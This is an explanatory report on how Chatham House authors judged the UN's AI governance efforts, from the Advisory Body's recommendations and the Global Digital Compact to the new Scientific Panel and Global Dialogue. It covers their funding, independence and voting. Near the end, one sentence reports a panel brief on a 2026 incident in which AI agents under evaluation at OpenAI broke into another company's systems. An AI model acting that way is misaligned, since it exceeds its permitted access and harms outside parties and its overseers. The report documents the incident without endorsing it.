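# Chatham House on UN-led AI governance and the Global Digital Compact

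## What did the UN propose for AI, and what did governments adopt?

Since 2023 the United Nations has been trying to give every country a place in discussions about how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). A group of experts first advised the Secretary-General, António Guterres, on what the UN should do. In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology and AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, set up two bodies, neither of which can make rules: a scientific panel that assesses evidence on AI, and a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss policy. Chatham House, the London institute of international affairs, has published commentary at each stage.

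Chatham House's Digital Society Programme studies how governments and companies govern new technology, and its *Digital Society Programme* page lists AI first among its research areas. According to *Our editorial standards*, the institute takes no policy positions of its own, and authors are responsible for the opinions they express. Internal and outside reviewers read its research papers and reports, while policy papers get internal review only. In-house editors handle expert comments, which are short signed articles on current events, and the institute mentions no peer review for them.

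### The Advisory Body and its seven recommendations

Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) in October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. The UN chose them from more than 2,000 nominations. They published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report on 19 September 2024. The Advisory Body's press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), accompanied the final report. That report represents a "majority consensus", meaning that members affirmed broad agreement with it but did not have to endorse every point.

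Much of the case in that final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), rests on a count of who takes part. The Advisory Body picked seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked which member states had joined each one. The sample consisted of:

- the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies
- the 2019 AI principles of the G20
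- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention
- a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI
- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 (two initiatives)

Seven countries belonged to all seven initiatives, and 118 belonged to none. Of those 118, 48 were from the UN's African group and 44 from its Asia-Pacific group, each of which has 54 members. Another 25 were Latin American or Caribbean, and one was Eastern European. Every member of the Western group had joined at least one initiative.

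The first half of that comparison is weaker than it looks, because the seven countries are the members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US) and the sample included a G7 statement. No other country could have joined all seven initiatives. The figure of 118 does not have this problem, because joining any one initiative was enough to take a country off the list. It does depend on the Advisory Body's decision to exclude regional initiatives and the UN's own texts, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. That seems a fair way to show a gap outside the UN, but it does not mean that 118 countries had no AI agreement of any kind.

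The Advisory Body thought exclusion made governance less effective as well as less fair. It argued that rules covering only some countries cannot prevent a race to the bottom on safety or deal with incidents that cross borders. It also complained of poor coordination between existing initiatives, including within the UN, and of commitments that nobody carried out.

The Advisory Body first recommended an international scientific panel, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as one model. The panel would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on how AI could help development, and ad hoc reports when new risks emerged. The Advisory Body also proposed a twice-yearly policy dialogue alongside existing UN meetings, where states could voluntarily share information about AI incidents that had stretched or overwhelmed their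 agencies. It also wanted a standards exchange to keep a register of definitions and technical standards. By mid-2024 the main international standards organisations had adopted 117 AI-related standards but had not agreed on definitions of terms as basic as "fairness" and "safety".

Three further proposals dealt with resources. A capacity development network would link UN-affiliated centres and offer officials and researchers training, computing power and data. A global fund would collect money and in-kind gifts for countries that could not otherwise get these resources. Its stated aim was to "put a floor under the AI divide", with no promise to close it. The Advisory Body noted that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. It conceded that this was only a proxy, since most such clusters lack the chips that advanced AI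 needs. A global data framework would set common definitions and principles for AI training data, including standards on where the data comes from.

The seventh recommendation was to create a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, to support the other six. The Advisory Body did not ask for an international agency with powers to monitor, verify or enforce. It cited the practical difficulty of building institutions on that scale, and said the calculation might change if the risks became more acute.

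### What governments took into the Compact

Meanwhile, governments were separately negotiating the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), in talks led by Sweden and Zambia. The General Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Advisory Body had published its final report three days earlier, so most of the negotiations took place before its final recommendations were public.

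The negotiations were difficult, and the main split was between developing and developed countries, according to Aishwarya Narayanan's April 2025 policy brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. Developing countries wanted the UN at the centre of digital governance. Developed countries preferred a multi-stakeholder approach, which would include companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments, and they resisted new UN bodies, including those the Advisory Body was considering. Opposition was strongest to the proposed office, which critics feared would duplicate the work of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies.

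AI is the last of five objectives in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. Governments gave four general undertakings there:

- to assess where AI is heading and promote scientific understanding of it
- to support the "interoperability and compatibility" of governance approaches, so that different countries' rules can work together
- to help build the capacity to develop, use and govern AI, especially in developing countries
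- to promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight"

Governments then committed to establish a scientific panel "within the United Nations", with balanced geographic representation, and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside existing UN meetings.

The Compact uses softer wording for the Advisory Body's other ideas. Governments called on standards organisations to collaborate, encouraged partnerships on training and computing power, and asked the Secretary-General to draw up voluntary financing options. Under the Compact's other objectives, governments committed to develop and maintain safe open AI models by 2030, and called on technology companies to build safeguards into model training and identify AI-generated material. The Compact is not legally binding and applies only outside the military domain.

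Some softly worded commitments still led to action. Governments had asked only for a proposal for an office, but within months the office itself existed. On 1 January 2025 the staff of the Secretary-General's technology envoy became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which oversees the Compact and covers digital technology in general, not only AI. A capacity-building network followed in Geneva on 5 July 2026. Its members give slightly different figures for its size. HIIG (2026), the Berlin internet research institute that became its first German member, counts more than 20 countries, while Fudan University's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* gives 19 countries and nearly 30 centres and organisations.

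The proposed AI fund has made less progress. Governments had requested financing options, and Guterres responded in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He suggested a voluntary Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, enough to bring a group of the least-equipped countries up to a basic level over two to four years. United Nations in India reported that he was still asking for the money in February 2026, with a target of $3 billion. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page, part of its tracker for the Compact, nevertheless lists the item as completed, which is accurate because governments had requested a report on financing and received one.

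| Advisory Body's recommendation | What governments put in the Compact | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Commitment to establish it | 40-member panel at work since February |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | Commitment to initiate it, with no set frequency | Yearly dialogue; first session in July |
| Standards exchange | Call on standards organisations to collaborate | No exchange in the 2025 resolution; interoperability is a dialogue topic |
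| Capacity development network | Encouragement of partnerships and use of existing UN mechanisms | Network of centres launched in July |
| Global fund | Request for voluntary financing options | Options published in 2025; Guterres still seeking $3 billion in February |
| Global data framework | Working group on data governance for development, not specific to AI training data | Progress report due by the Assembly session that opened in September |
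| AI office in the Secretariat | Request for a proposal for a digital coordination office | ODET, in operation since January 2025 |

### The Scientific Panel

The Compact left the design of the two new bodies to further talks led by Costa Rica and Spain. The General Assembly adopted the outcome without a vote on 26 August 2025 as resolution A/RES/79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

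The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 candidates, taking governments' nominations into account, and the General Assembly then appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and must continue to do so if appointed. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

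The first call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Assembly appointed 19 women and 21 men in February 2026. On 3 March the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley Park summit, not the UN.

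The panel's main product is an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report that synthesises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It can also publish thematic briefs on subjects it chooses, form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, and military AI is outside its remit. The Assembly gave it no right to demand information from AI companies or test their systems, so it depends on what others publish or agree to share. The United Nations states that the panel's findings need no UN review or approval, which gives it some protection from interference.

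The panel's only compulsory report is annual, so it seems generous of UN officials to call the panel an early-warning system, a phrase that does not appear in the resolution. The Advisory Body had proposed a panel that would publish quarterly digests and ad hoc reports on new risks. Under the resolution, the panel can raise urgent matters only in a thematic brief or an update to the Assembly.

### The Global Dialogue

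The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. That is half as often as the Advisory Body wanted. Governments have their own high-level segment within a plenary that is also open to companies, researchers and civil society. The Assembly gave it seven topics:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity between countries
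- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the interoperability of governance approaches
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

Reporting AI incidents, which the Advisory Body had suggested as a use for the forum, is not on the list.

The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, again one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society groups, notes that governments do not negotiate this summary, "which reduces its political weight". A government can attend and have its position recorded without taking on any new obligation.

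The second session has a harder job, because its co-chairs must consult governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Compact. On 16 October 2026 the President gave that task to the permanent representatives of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea, as Joris de Mooij reports in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). They will hold the session in New York on 3–4 May 2027. Any agreement governments reach will be a non-binding input to further talks.

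### Support and review

The Assembly gave neither body a dedicated budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must publish. ODET coordinates the panel's secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. ODET, ITU and UNESCO also support the Global Dialogue, together with the Secretary-General's executive office.

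The two bodies have no expiry date, but the UN General Assembly may decide whether to continue their terms of reference when it reviews the Compact during its 82nd session. The Center on International Cooperation dates that review to September 2027. The Scientific Panel's first members have terms that run into 2029, so governments could rewrite or end the panel's mandate about halfway through those terms.

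## What did Chatham House ask for before the Compact was adopted?

Chatham House was working on the UN's digital plans before the Advisory Body existed. Most of what its staff and outside contributors wanted is in four texts from 2023 and 2024: a submission on the Compact, two expert comments and a collection of essays. The texts do not set out a single programme, and their authors disagree about whether an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would suit AI.

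### Digital commons and the Compact consultation

The earliest text is probably Chatham House's *Submission on GDC inputs*, which came out of an online workshop with people from industry, universities and civil society. It is an undated working draft, and whether the institute filed it in this form is unclear. Its headings match four of the eight topics that Data4SDGs, a partnership on development data, listed for the UN's public consultation on the Compact. The UN took submissions until 30 April 2023, so the draft probably dates from early that year.

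All the participants had long experience of working on digital commons, which are shared technology or information that users help to govern, such as Wikipedia and much open-source software. Unsurprisingly, they recommended digital commons for almost everything. The draft is therefore better evidence of what committed supporters wanted than of expert opinion in general.

The participants argued that digital commons already support much of the world's technology. They said companies and authoritarian states had taken over most open systems because those systems lacked institutions strong enough to resist. They proposed "polycentric" governance, in which many overlapping bodies make decisions and none is in overall charge. The idea comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. The participants wanted to build on the Internet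 Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting open to companies and civil society as well as governments. Where governments could not agree, the participants favoured technical designs that would let each country apply its own version while keeping the systems as interoperable as possible.

They had several proposals for AI:

- Nobody should deploy an AI system until the public has information about its usefulness and safety.
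- Governments should form intergovernmental institutions that allow fast innovation under a democratic mandate.
- Regulators should not rely chiefly on risk classes fixed in advance. They should look at how a system could change social norms, and assume in most cases that the effect will be significant.
- Companies should contribute to the commons and make products that outsiders can assess.

When the participants doubted risk classes, they were questioning the kind of law the EU was then drafting, which puts stricter duties on uses that legislators have listed as high-risk. They thought risk was very hard to foresee, which is a reasonable objection to a fixed list. But "normative impact" is no easier to foresee, and they did not explain how a regulator would measure it.

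Two other proposals have gaps. The participants thought the public should have a right to "fully understand" AI, but the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI later observed that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control it or predict how it will develop. The proposed democratic mandate would come from national governments, but many UN members are not democracies. This is a bigger problem for a body that every government can join than for a club of like-minded countries.

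### The case against a nuclear-style agency

In May 2023 a group of industry leaders and scientists compared the threat from AI with that of nuclear war. Guterres and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both suggested an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. In June, Afina and Lewis (2023) rejected the comparison in an expert comment, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*.

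Their main reason is that nuclear weapons require special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These leave measurable traces, so inspectors can uncover secret work, and governments can block a weapons programme by controlling access to them. AI, by contrast, is essentially software with many uses, and some developers publish their models for anyone to copy. Afina and Lewis concluded that AI would be "difficult, if not impossible, to contain" and that IAEA-style inspections would not work.

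They conceded that training an AI model can take heavy investment and supercomputers, and this is the weak point in their argument. An inspector who cannot trace every copy of a finished model might still find the data centre where it was trained. Their argument about materials therefore seems strong against controlling how AI spreads, but much weaker against monitoring the largest training projects.

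Afina and Lewis also pointed out that governments founded the IAEA after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do. By contrast, in June 2023 they saw "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI. They wanted that possibility studied step by step, and worried that it was distracting people from harms already affecting ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. Anyone relying on this mid-2023 judgement now would need to check it against later models.

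Two years later, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* added a strategic reason. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old weapon changes the country's position in the world. AI's strategic value is a matter of degree, so a treaty would have no single threshold to enforce.

For AI products, Afina and Lewis preferred something like the US Food and Drug Administration. Developers would release a product in stages, with audits and an assessment of its direct and indirect effects. At the international level, they suggested an agency inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The agency would supply evidence, support negotiations and carry out long-term research. It could be new, or ITU could take on the work, since it already combines technical standards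 with regulations that governments revise regularly. They named the Compact talks as one place to discuss the proposal.

### A "CERN for AI" and a role for companies

A year later Chatham House published *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance*, a collection of nine essays by Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues (2024). Many of the contributors worked outside Chatham House. One of them, Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, examined a proposal for a "CERN for AI". European governments set up CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to share equipment that no single country could afford. An AI version would pool money, computing power and researchers, probably more to study safety than to build new products.

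Jones thought such a laboratory would need its own data centres and privileged access to leading companies' models and training data. Supporters expect it to produce tools that companies have little commercial reason to supply, such as robustness tests, auditing tools and datasets for detecting bias. It could also offer researchers an alternative to working for a large technology company. CERN's governance also appeals to supporters because each member state has one vote on its council, which makes it harder for any one government to take control.

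The most serious difficulty is probably access to the most capable models. The laboratory would be unlikely to have its own, so unless the law obliged companies to share information, it would depend on what they chose to disclose and would hear about problems late. CERN does not have this problem because it runs its own accelerator. Fuller access would bring a different risk, because copying a model for testing could help it spread before anyone had tested it adequately.

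Jones listed other obstacles, including cost, a shortage of chips and the rivalry between the US and China. Some risks also appear only when people use a system in a particular setting, so laboratory researchers may miss them. Jones called the idea credible for parts of safety research but accepted that it might prove "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary", and suggested that the IPCC, the IAEA or the UN's civil aviation agency might offer a better model. Afina and Lewis had ruled out the IAEA model in a Chatham House publication a year earlier.

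Mira Lane and Stacey King, who both worked at Google, wrote the collection's essay on multi-stakeholder governance. They argued that commercial competition and national rivalry were dividing companies and governments when they needed to cooperate. They wanted everyone to start with existing laws and institutions, then work together on the gaps. Regulators, for example, could ask technical standards bodies whether a proposed rule was workable. Lane and King also called for wider access to computing power, public data and expertise, so that academics and civil society groups could take part.

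They said that society could not leave the critical decisions to developers alone, but they did not say who should decide when companies and the public disagree, which is the hardest question for any multi-stakeholder process. They also wanted to protect intellectual property when companies disclose details of training data, as one would expect from Google employees. That position is not necessarily wrong, but the collection's summary includes a warning about the moral hazard of giving private firms a leading role in governing technology they sell.

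The UN hardly figures in these essays. Alex Krasodomski, the editor, wrote in the introduction that national governments had been slow to respond to digital technology and that multilateral institutions had been "even slower". Krasodomski, Jones, Lane and King did not mention the Advisory Body or the Compact, although the Advisory Body had published its interim report six months earlier.

Another contributor, Thomas Schneider, promoted a different route to worldwide rules, the Council of Europe's AI convention. Schneider chaired the committee that negotiated the convention, a binding treaty open to any country that upholds human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The negotiators left countries free to apply its principles through their own legal systems, hoping more would join. Ten non-European countries, including the US, Japan and Argentina, took part in the negotiations, but no African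 country did. Unlike the Compact, such a treaty can bind its members, but it does little for the countries that the Advisory Body found missing from existing initiatives.

### Scientists and political disagreement

The fourth text, Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration*, appeared on 18 July 2024, two months before governments adopted the Compact. It notes that governments mean different things by AI "safety". Canada, the US, the UK and the EU all had risk-based approaches rooted in rights, but they defined levels of risk differently and put different duties on developers. China defined risk more in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. The paper argues that states will never fully agree on one definition, but they can still compare evidence and identify where different methods of managing risk achieve the same result.

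Scientists may find this easier than politicians because they are used to scrutiny and can admit uncertainty. The comment's main examples are the IPCC and the interim International AI Safety Report, published in May 2024. Scientists from 30 countries, including China and Saudi Arabia, contributed to the interim report. They set out what they did not know about AI's capabilities and risks, and did not insist on a single definition of safety. Two months earlier, Chinese and Western scientists had met in Beijing to discuss "red lines" for AI.

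These examples show that scientists from rival countries can meet and agree on a text, but not that any government changed its policy as a result. According to the comment, the value of such exchanges depends on whether their findings reach policymakers. The IPCC is also an awkward example of a scientist-led body, since governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line. That gives governments a stake in the findings but also lets them soften the wording.

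The comment also warns that scientific venues are not free from politics. Some scientists bring their own political bias, and policymakers can "co-opt, re-frame or even blame" supposedly independent experts. As safeguards, it recommends protecting the independence and funding of scientific exchanges and including more disciplines and more countries outside the West. It mentions the scientific panel in the draft Compact only briefly, as one of several promising arrangements.

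### How the requests compare with what followed

Chatham House does not appear to have published a direct response to the Advisory Body's final report, so its commentary on it is mostly indirect. Readers can still compare what Chatham House's authors had requested with what the Advisory Body and governments then did. A match does not prove influence, because many people were making similar proposals. Afina and Lewis presented the agency they proposed as an extension of Guterres's plan for an advisory body.

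The scientific panel is the closest match, and the IPCC was again a model. Timo Harakka, a Finnish member of parliament, welcomed the panel in *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* (Hendrix, 2024), a set of seven responses collected for Tech Policy Press. He hoped it would assess AI's progress, estimate real probabilities of risk and give policy advice. Governments later ruled out prescriptive advice. The panel is also narrower than the agency Afina and Lewis had in mind, which would have helped with negotiations.

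The Advisory Body objected to a powerful agency on practical grounds, whereas Afina and Lewis thought nuclear-style inspection was technically wrong for AI. The Advisory Body also noted that governments had built regimes to limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as those weapons grew more powerful. That leaves open the possibility of a nuclear-style regime for AI, which Afina and Lewis had rejected.

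Supporters of digital commons got some of what they wanted. In the Compact, governments recognised open-source software, open data and open AI models as "digital public goods" if they respect privacy and do no harm. Rebecca MacKinnon of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, welcomed this in Hendrix's collection but feared that governments would support only top-down projects. A ministry or company can publish an open model without giving its users any say in how it is run. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI came closer to the workshop's idea when it recommended data trusts, in which people pool their data and trustees control access on terms the owners set.

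The proposals for checks before release made little progress. Governments called on technology companies to be more transparent and to publish reports that others can audit, but the Compact has no requirement to inform the public before deployment and no staged approval like the US drug regulator's. Governments also endorsed a "risk-based approach" to AI, which neither requires nor discourages fixed risk classes.

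Governments also asked companies to "co-develop industry accountability frameworks". Jan Rydzak of the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on their social impact, thought this looked like self-regulation by an industry with a poor record. Lauren Compere, who works for an investment firm, agreed that companies should not lead the design of rules that hold them to account, but also expected the Compact to help investors make consistent demands. Lane and King had left this problem unresolved.

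The Advisory Body adopted the CERN comparison but changed its purpose. It imagined a "distributed-CERN", a network of centres, with at least one or two in each region, where researchers could share computing time. This would help people who lack computing power but would not give independent researchers access to the leading companies' models, which Jones had considered essential for studying the models' safety.

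Some outside critics thought the UN was centralising too much, a worry similar to the one behind the Chatham House workshop's case for polycentric governance. Global Partners Digital (GPD) had supported the Advisory Body's members throughout their work but criticised their final report in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024). GPD feared that a single office, probably in New York, would give civil society fewer ways to take part than the existing UN agencies and forums. It also thought the report was a "plug-in" proposal that filled gaps without first settling what the UN should do, and that the Advisory Body had retreated too far from its earlier emphasis on harmonising standards. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, called the Compact "weak and vague" and expected it to move internet debates further into the UN, where governments have more control.

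However, a small developing country may have more influence in one meeting where it has a seat by right than in a dozen forums that take staff and travel money to follow. The eventual arrangements are also less centralised than GPD feared, since ITU and UNESCO share the work with ODET.

Critics at Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, were more concerned about wealth and power. In *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's "Governing AI for Humanity"*, Timcke (2024) argued that the Advisory Body had paid too little attention to who owns data centres and which laws govern them, and had treated redistribution as a distant prospect. Timcke also called the exclusion of weapons a significant error. Alison Gillwald, who leads the think tank, thought negotiators had weakened the Compact's commitments on equity and on funding beyond AI, but that any agreement was "perhaps a triumph" given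 the state of world politics. The Chatham House texts contained little on funding. Lane and King wanted wider access to computing power but did not say who would pay for it, whereas the Advisory Body had at least proposed a fund.

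## How did Chatham House judge the new UN panel and dialogue?

Isabella Wilkinson assessed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in a Chatham House expert comment, *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?*, on 18 September 2025, three weeks after the General Assembly created them. She called them a "symbolic triumph" but expected them to be "mostly powerless".

Both judgements can be true. Every member state has a place in the new forum, and governments agreed to create it by consensus. But neither body can make anyone do anything. The wide support probably depended on that weakness. The US and China could both let the resolution pass because it put no obligations on them, and it is hard to imagine either accepting a body with power to inspect its companies.

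Wilkinson still thought the forum could set the agenda on AI's risks and opportunities, and in time produce non-binding norms that influence governments. In the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who had led research for the Advisory Body, described one way this could happen. Governments with different policies would first agree on the technical facts, as they have on climate change through the IPCC, then negotiate. Fournier-Tombs called technical consensus "a necessary prerequisite" for any global commitment. That goes too far, since governments had already made AI commitments in the Compact before any panel existed. But shared facts should help when 193 governments have very different levels of expertise.

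In October 2025 the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, repeated the phrase "symbolic triumph" and most of Wilkinson's doubts. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) follows her wording so closely that it adds little independent support. AEI does add that panel members are unpaid, so experts from poorer countries may struggle to take part. Eight of the 40 members listed in the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) are nationals of African states. That is 20% of the panel, while African states make up 28% of the UN's membership. On this measure, Wilkinson was right to predict "more but not wholly equitable representation".

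### Money

Wilkinson liked the idea of a global AI fund for developing countries but saw substantial barriers to launching one while the US was cutting its UN funding. In February 2026 Guterres was still appealing for money for the fund. Wilkinson also understood that ODET, which runs the secretariat, would depend on voluntary contributions, including from technology firms. Some experts feared this would leave the new bodies short of money and open to political and corporate influence.

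A journalist raised the problem with Secretary-General Guterres at a press conference that same month. Governments had told Guterres to support the new bodies from existing resources, yet people at the UN were talking about running out of money in July, when the first Global Dialogue was due. According to *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres named no donor but answered that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" and that member states had an obligation to pay their dues.

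By July the Scientific Panel had four donors. In its report, the panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and acknowledges that it could not have done its work without them. Wilkinson was therefore right that it would depend on voluntary money. No AI company is on the list, so the most worrying version of her concern, dependence on AI companies, had not come about by then.

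But the list gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate cash from help in kind, as Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They did not treat these gaps as evidence that donors had influenced the panel. But they found it awkward that a body warning about the concentration of AI power relied on three rich governments and a private fund "rooted in technology-sector wealth". They wanted donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody could connect one government's money with a particular piece of work. Dignum had sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the panel, so she was not an opponent of the project.

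In September, Ahmed (2026) made a more serious allegation in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reporting that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties are less direct than company funding, but they raise the same doubt about independence.

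### The US and China

As the US pulled back from international organisations, Wilkinson noted concern about China's growing influence at the UN. During the Compact negotiations, China worked with the G77, a large bloc of developing countries, to promote state-centric governance, strict sovereignty and non-interference. In 2024 the General Assembly also passed a resolution on AI capacity-building that China sponsored.

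The US withdrawal became clear when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. Applications were open from 25 September to 31 October 2025, and Guterres submitted his 40 names on 4 February 2026. Eight days later the US asked for a recorded vote on the whole list. The vote was 117 in favour and two against (the US and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote, which does not mean they opposed the panel, but support was not universal.

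The "full consensus" that Wilkinson had praised lasted less than six months. The US had not forced a vote on the AI resolution in August, although the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that the US cast the only vote against a different resolution that day.

In February the US representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" and urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. This misdescribes the panel, which cannot regulate anything, but it makes more sense as a warning about what might come later. Two of the panel's 40 members are American, so US scientists are still taking part.

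US allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel alongside Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40 member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), so the vote did not divide the Assembly into American and Chinese camps. China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", which fits Wilkinson's account of what China wants from the UN.

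But supporters of a larger role for governments had already lost the argument over the panel's design. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN talks before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He recalled in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) that the bloc wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts. Developed countries opposed any channel for government influence, and the final resolution is closer to their position.

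### Should governments have a say in the panel's work?

Opponents of government involvement thought it would damage the panel's credibility. In *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role in AI*, Nabil (2025), of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation in Washington, made this case to the diplomats leading the negotiations. Nabil warned that without open nominations, the seats might go to scientists with close government ties instead of leading experts. Nabil also wanted the panel to publish competing views so that it would not avoid subjects scientists disagree on.

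Diplomats, officials and experts who met in New York in February 2026 shared the concern about credibility. According to the United Nations Foundation's summary of their discussion, *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), they thought the panel needed protection from commercial as well as political pressure. They also wanted clear rules on who writes, reviews and approves its reports.

The opposing argument is that governments tend to ignore findings they had no part in producing. In the Oxford white paper *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a council of 40 member states to approve both the experts and their annual report. Any council member could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority. Morse, Trager and Lall expected governments that had supported a report to publicise it and use it in policy.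 The drawback is that 27 governments could rewrite a scientific finding they disliked.

Both sides can cite the IPCC in support. Governments have a stake in its findings because they help choose the questions, review drafts and approve summaries. But an assessment takes six to seven years, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. Morse and colleagues wanted a two-thirds vote instead of the IPCC's consensus rule because getting every government to agree would take too long for an annual report.

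The February vote suggests that a seat on their council would probably not have won over the US, which objected to the UN working on AI at all. Smaller governments might value a chance to review the reports, but one report is not enough to tell whether they will ignore findings they did not approve.

Morse and colleagues also wanted stricter rules than the UN's on who could serve as an expert. They would have barred current employees of governments and companies from the main expert committee and given industry specialists a limited number of places in working groups. The UN requires members only to disclose their interests. Negotiators widely agreed that the panel should be protected from large technology companies, but Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at such companies in the US.

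Ukraine's representative supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member's links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists that member, Andrei Neznamov, as a managing director at Sberbank. The Oxford rule would have kept all five people off the main committee. The panel would also have lost some first-hand knowledge of how companies build AI, which is hard to replace because it cannot demand information from them.

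Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's reports or whether the panel set its own agenda. That doubt seems overstated. The Scientific Panel reports that it had "full discretion" over the content, and that UN University staff who helped with drafting answered to it on substance. It does, however, offer to take on new tasks from member states, which could give governments some influence over what it studies.

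Their complaint about members' interests is stronger, because the report contains no individual declarations of interests. They recommended publishing these declarations and setting up a standing committee that could exclude members from work where they had a conflict. In February the UK had asked the panel to publish its rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. Tucker and colleagues were still asking how it did these things in July.

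### Enforcement, speed and military AI

Wilkinson agreed with critics that the new bodies' inability to enforce their agenda was a weakness. Before governments settled the design, however, Nabil had argued that the UN should not try to impose AI rules, because it has no legal means of doing so and the attempt would distract it from more useful work, such as bringing together countries that disagree. The disagreement is mostly theoretical for now, since the two bodies have produced no rules to enforce. It would matter more if governments agreed on a safety standard and a leading AI country then ignored it.

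Wilkinson also doubted that UN institutions could keep up with the technology. She asked whether they could warn of a coming catastrophe and arrange the cooperation needed to prevent it. The panel has been faster than she feared. It produced its first report within about three months of first meeting, after a three-day gathering and more than 60 online meetings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a further brief, released on 21 September 2026, on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems.

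The panel can therefore issue a warning within months, at least after something has gone wrong. However, Oweke notes that the faster thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Governments are responsible for arranging a joint response, and Wilkinson's doubt about such a response remains.

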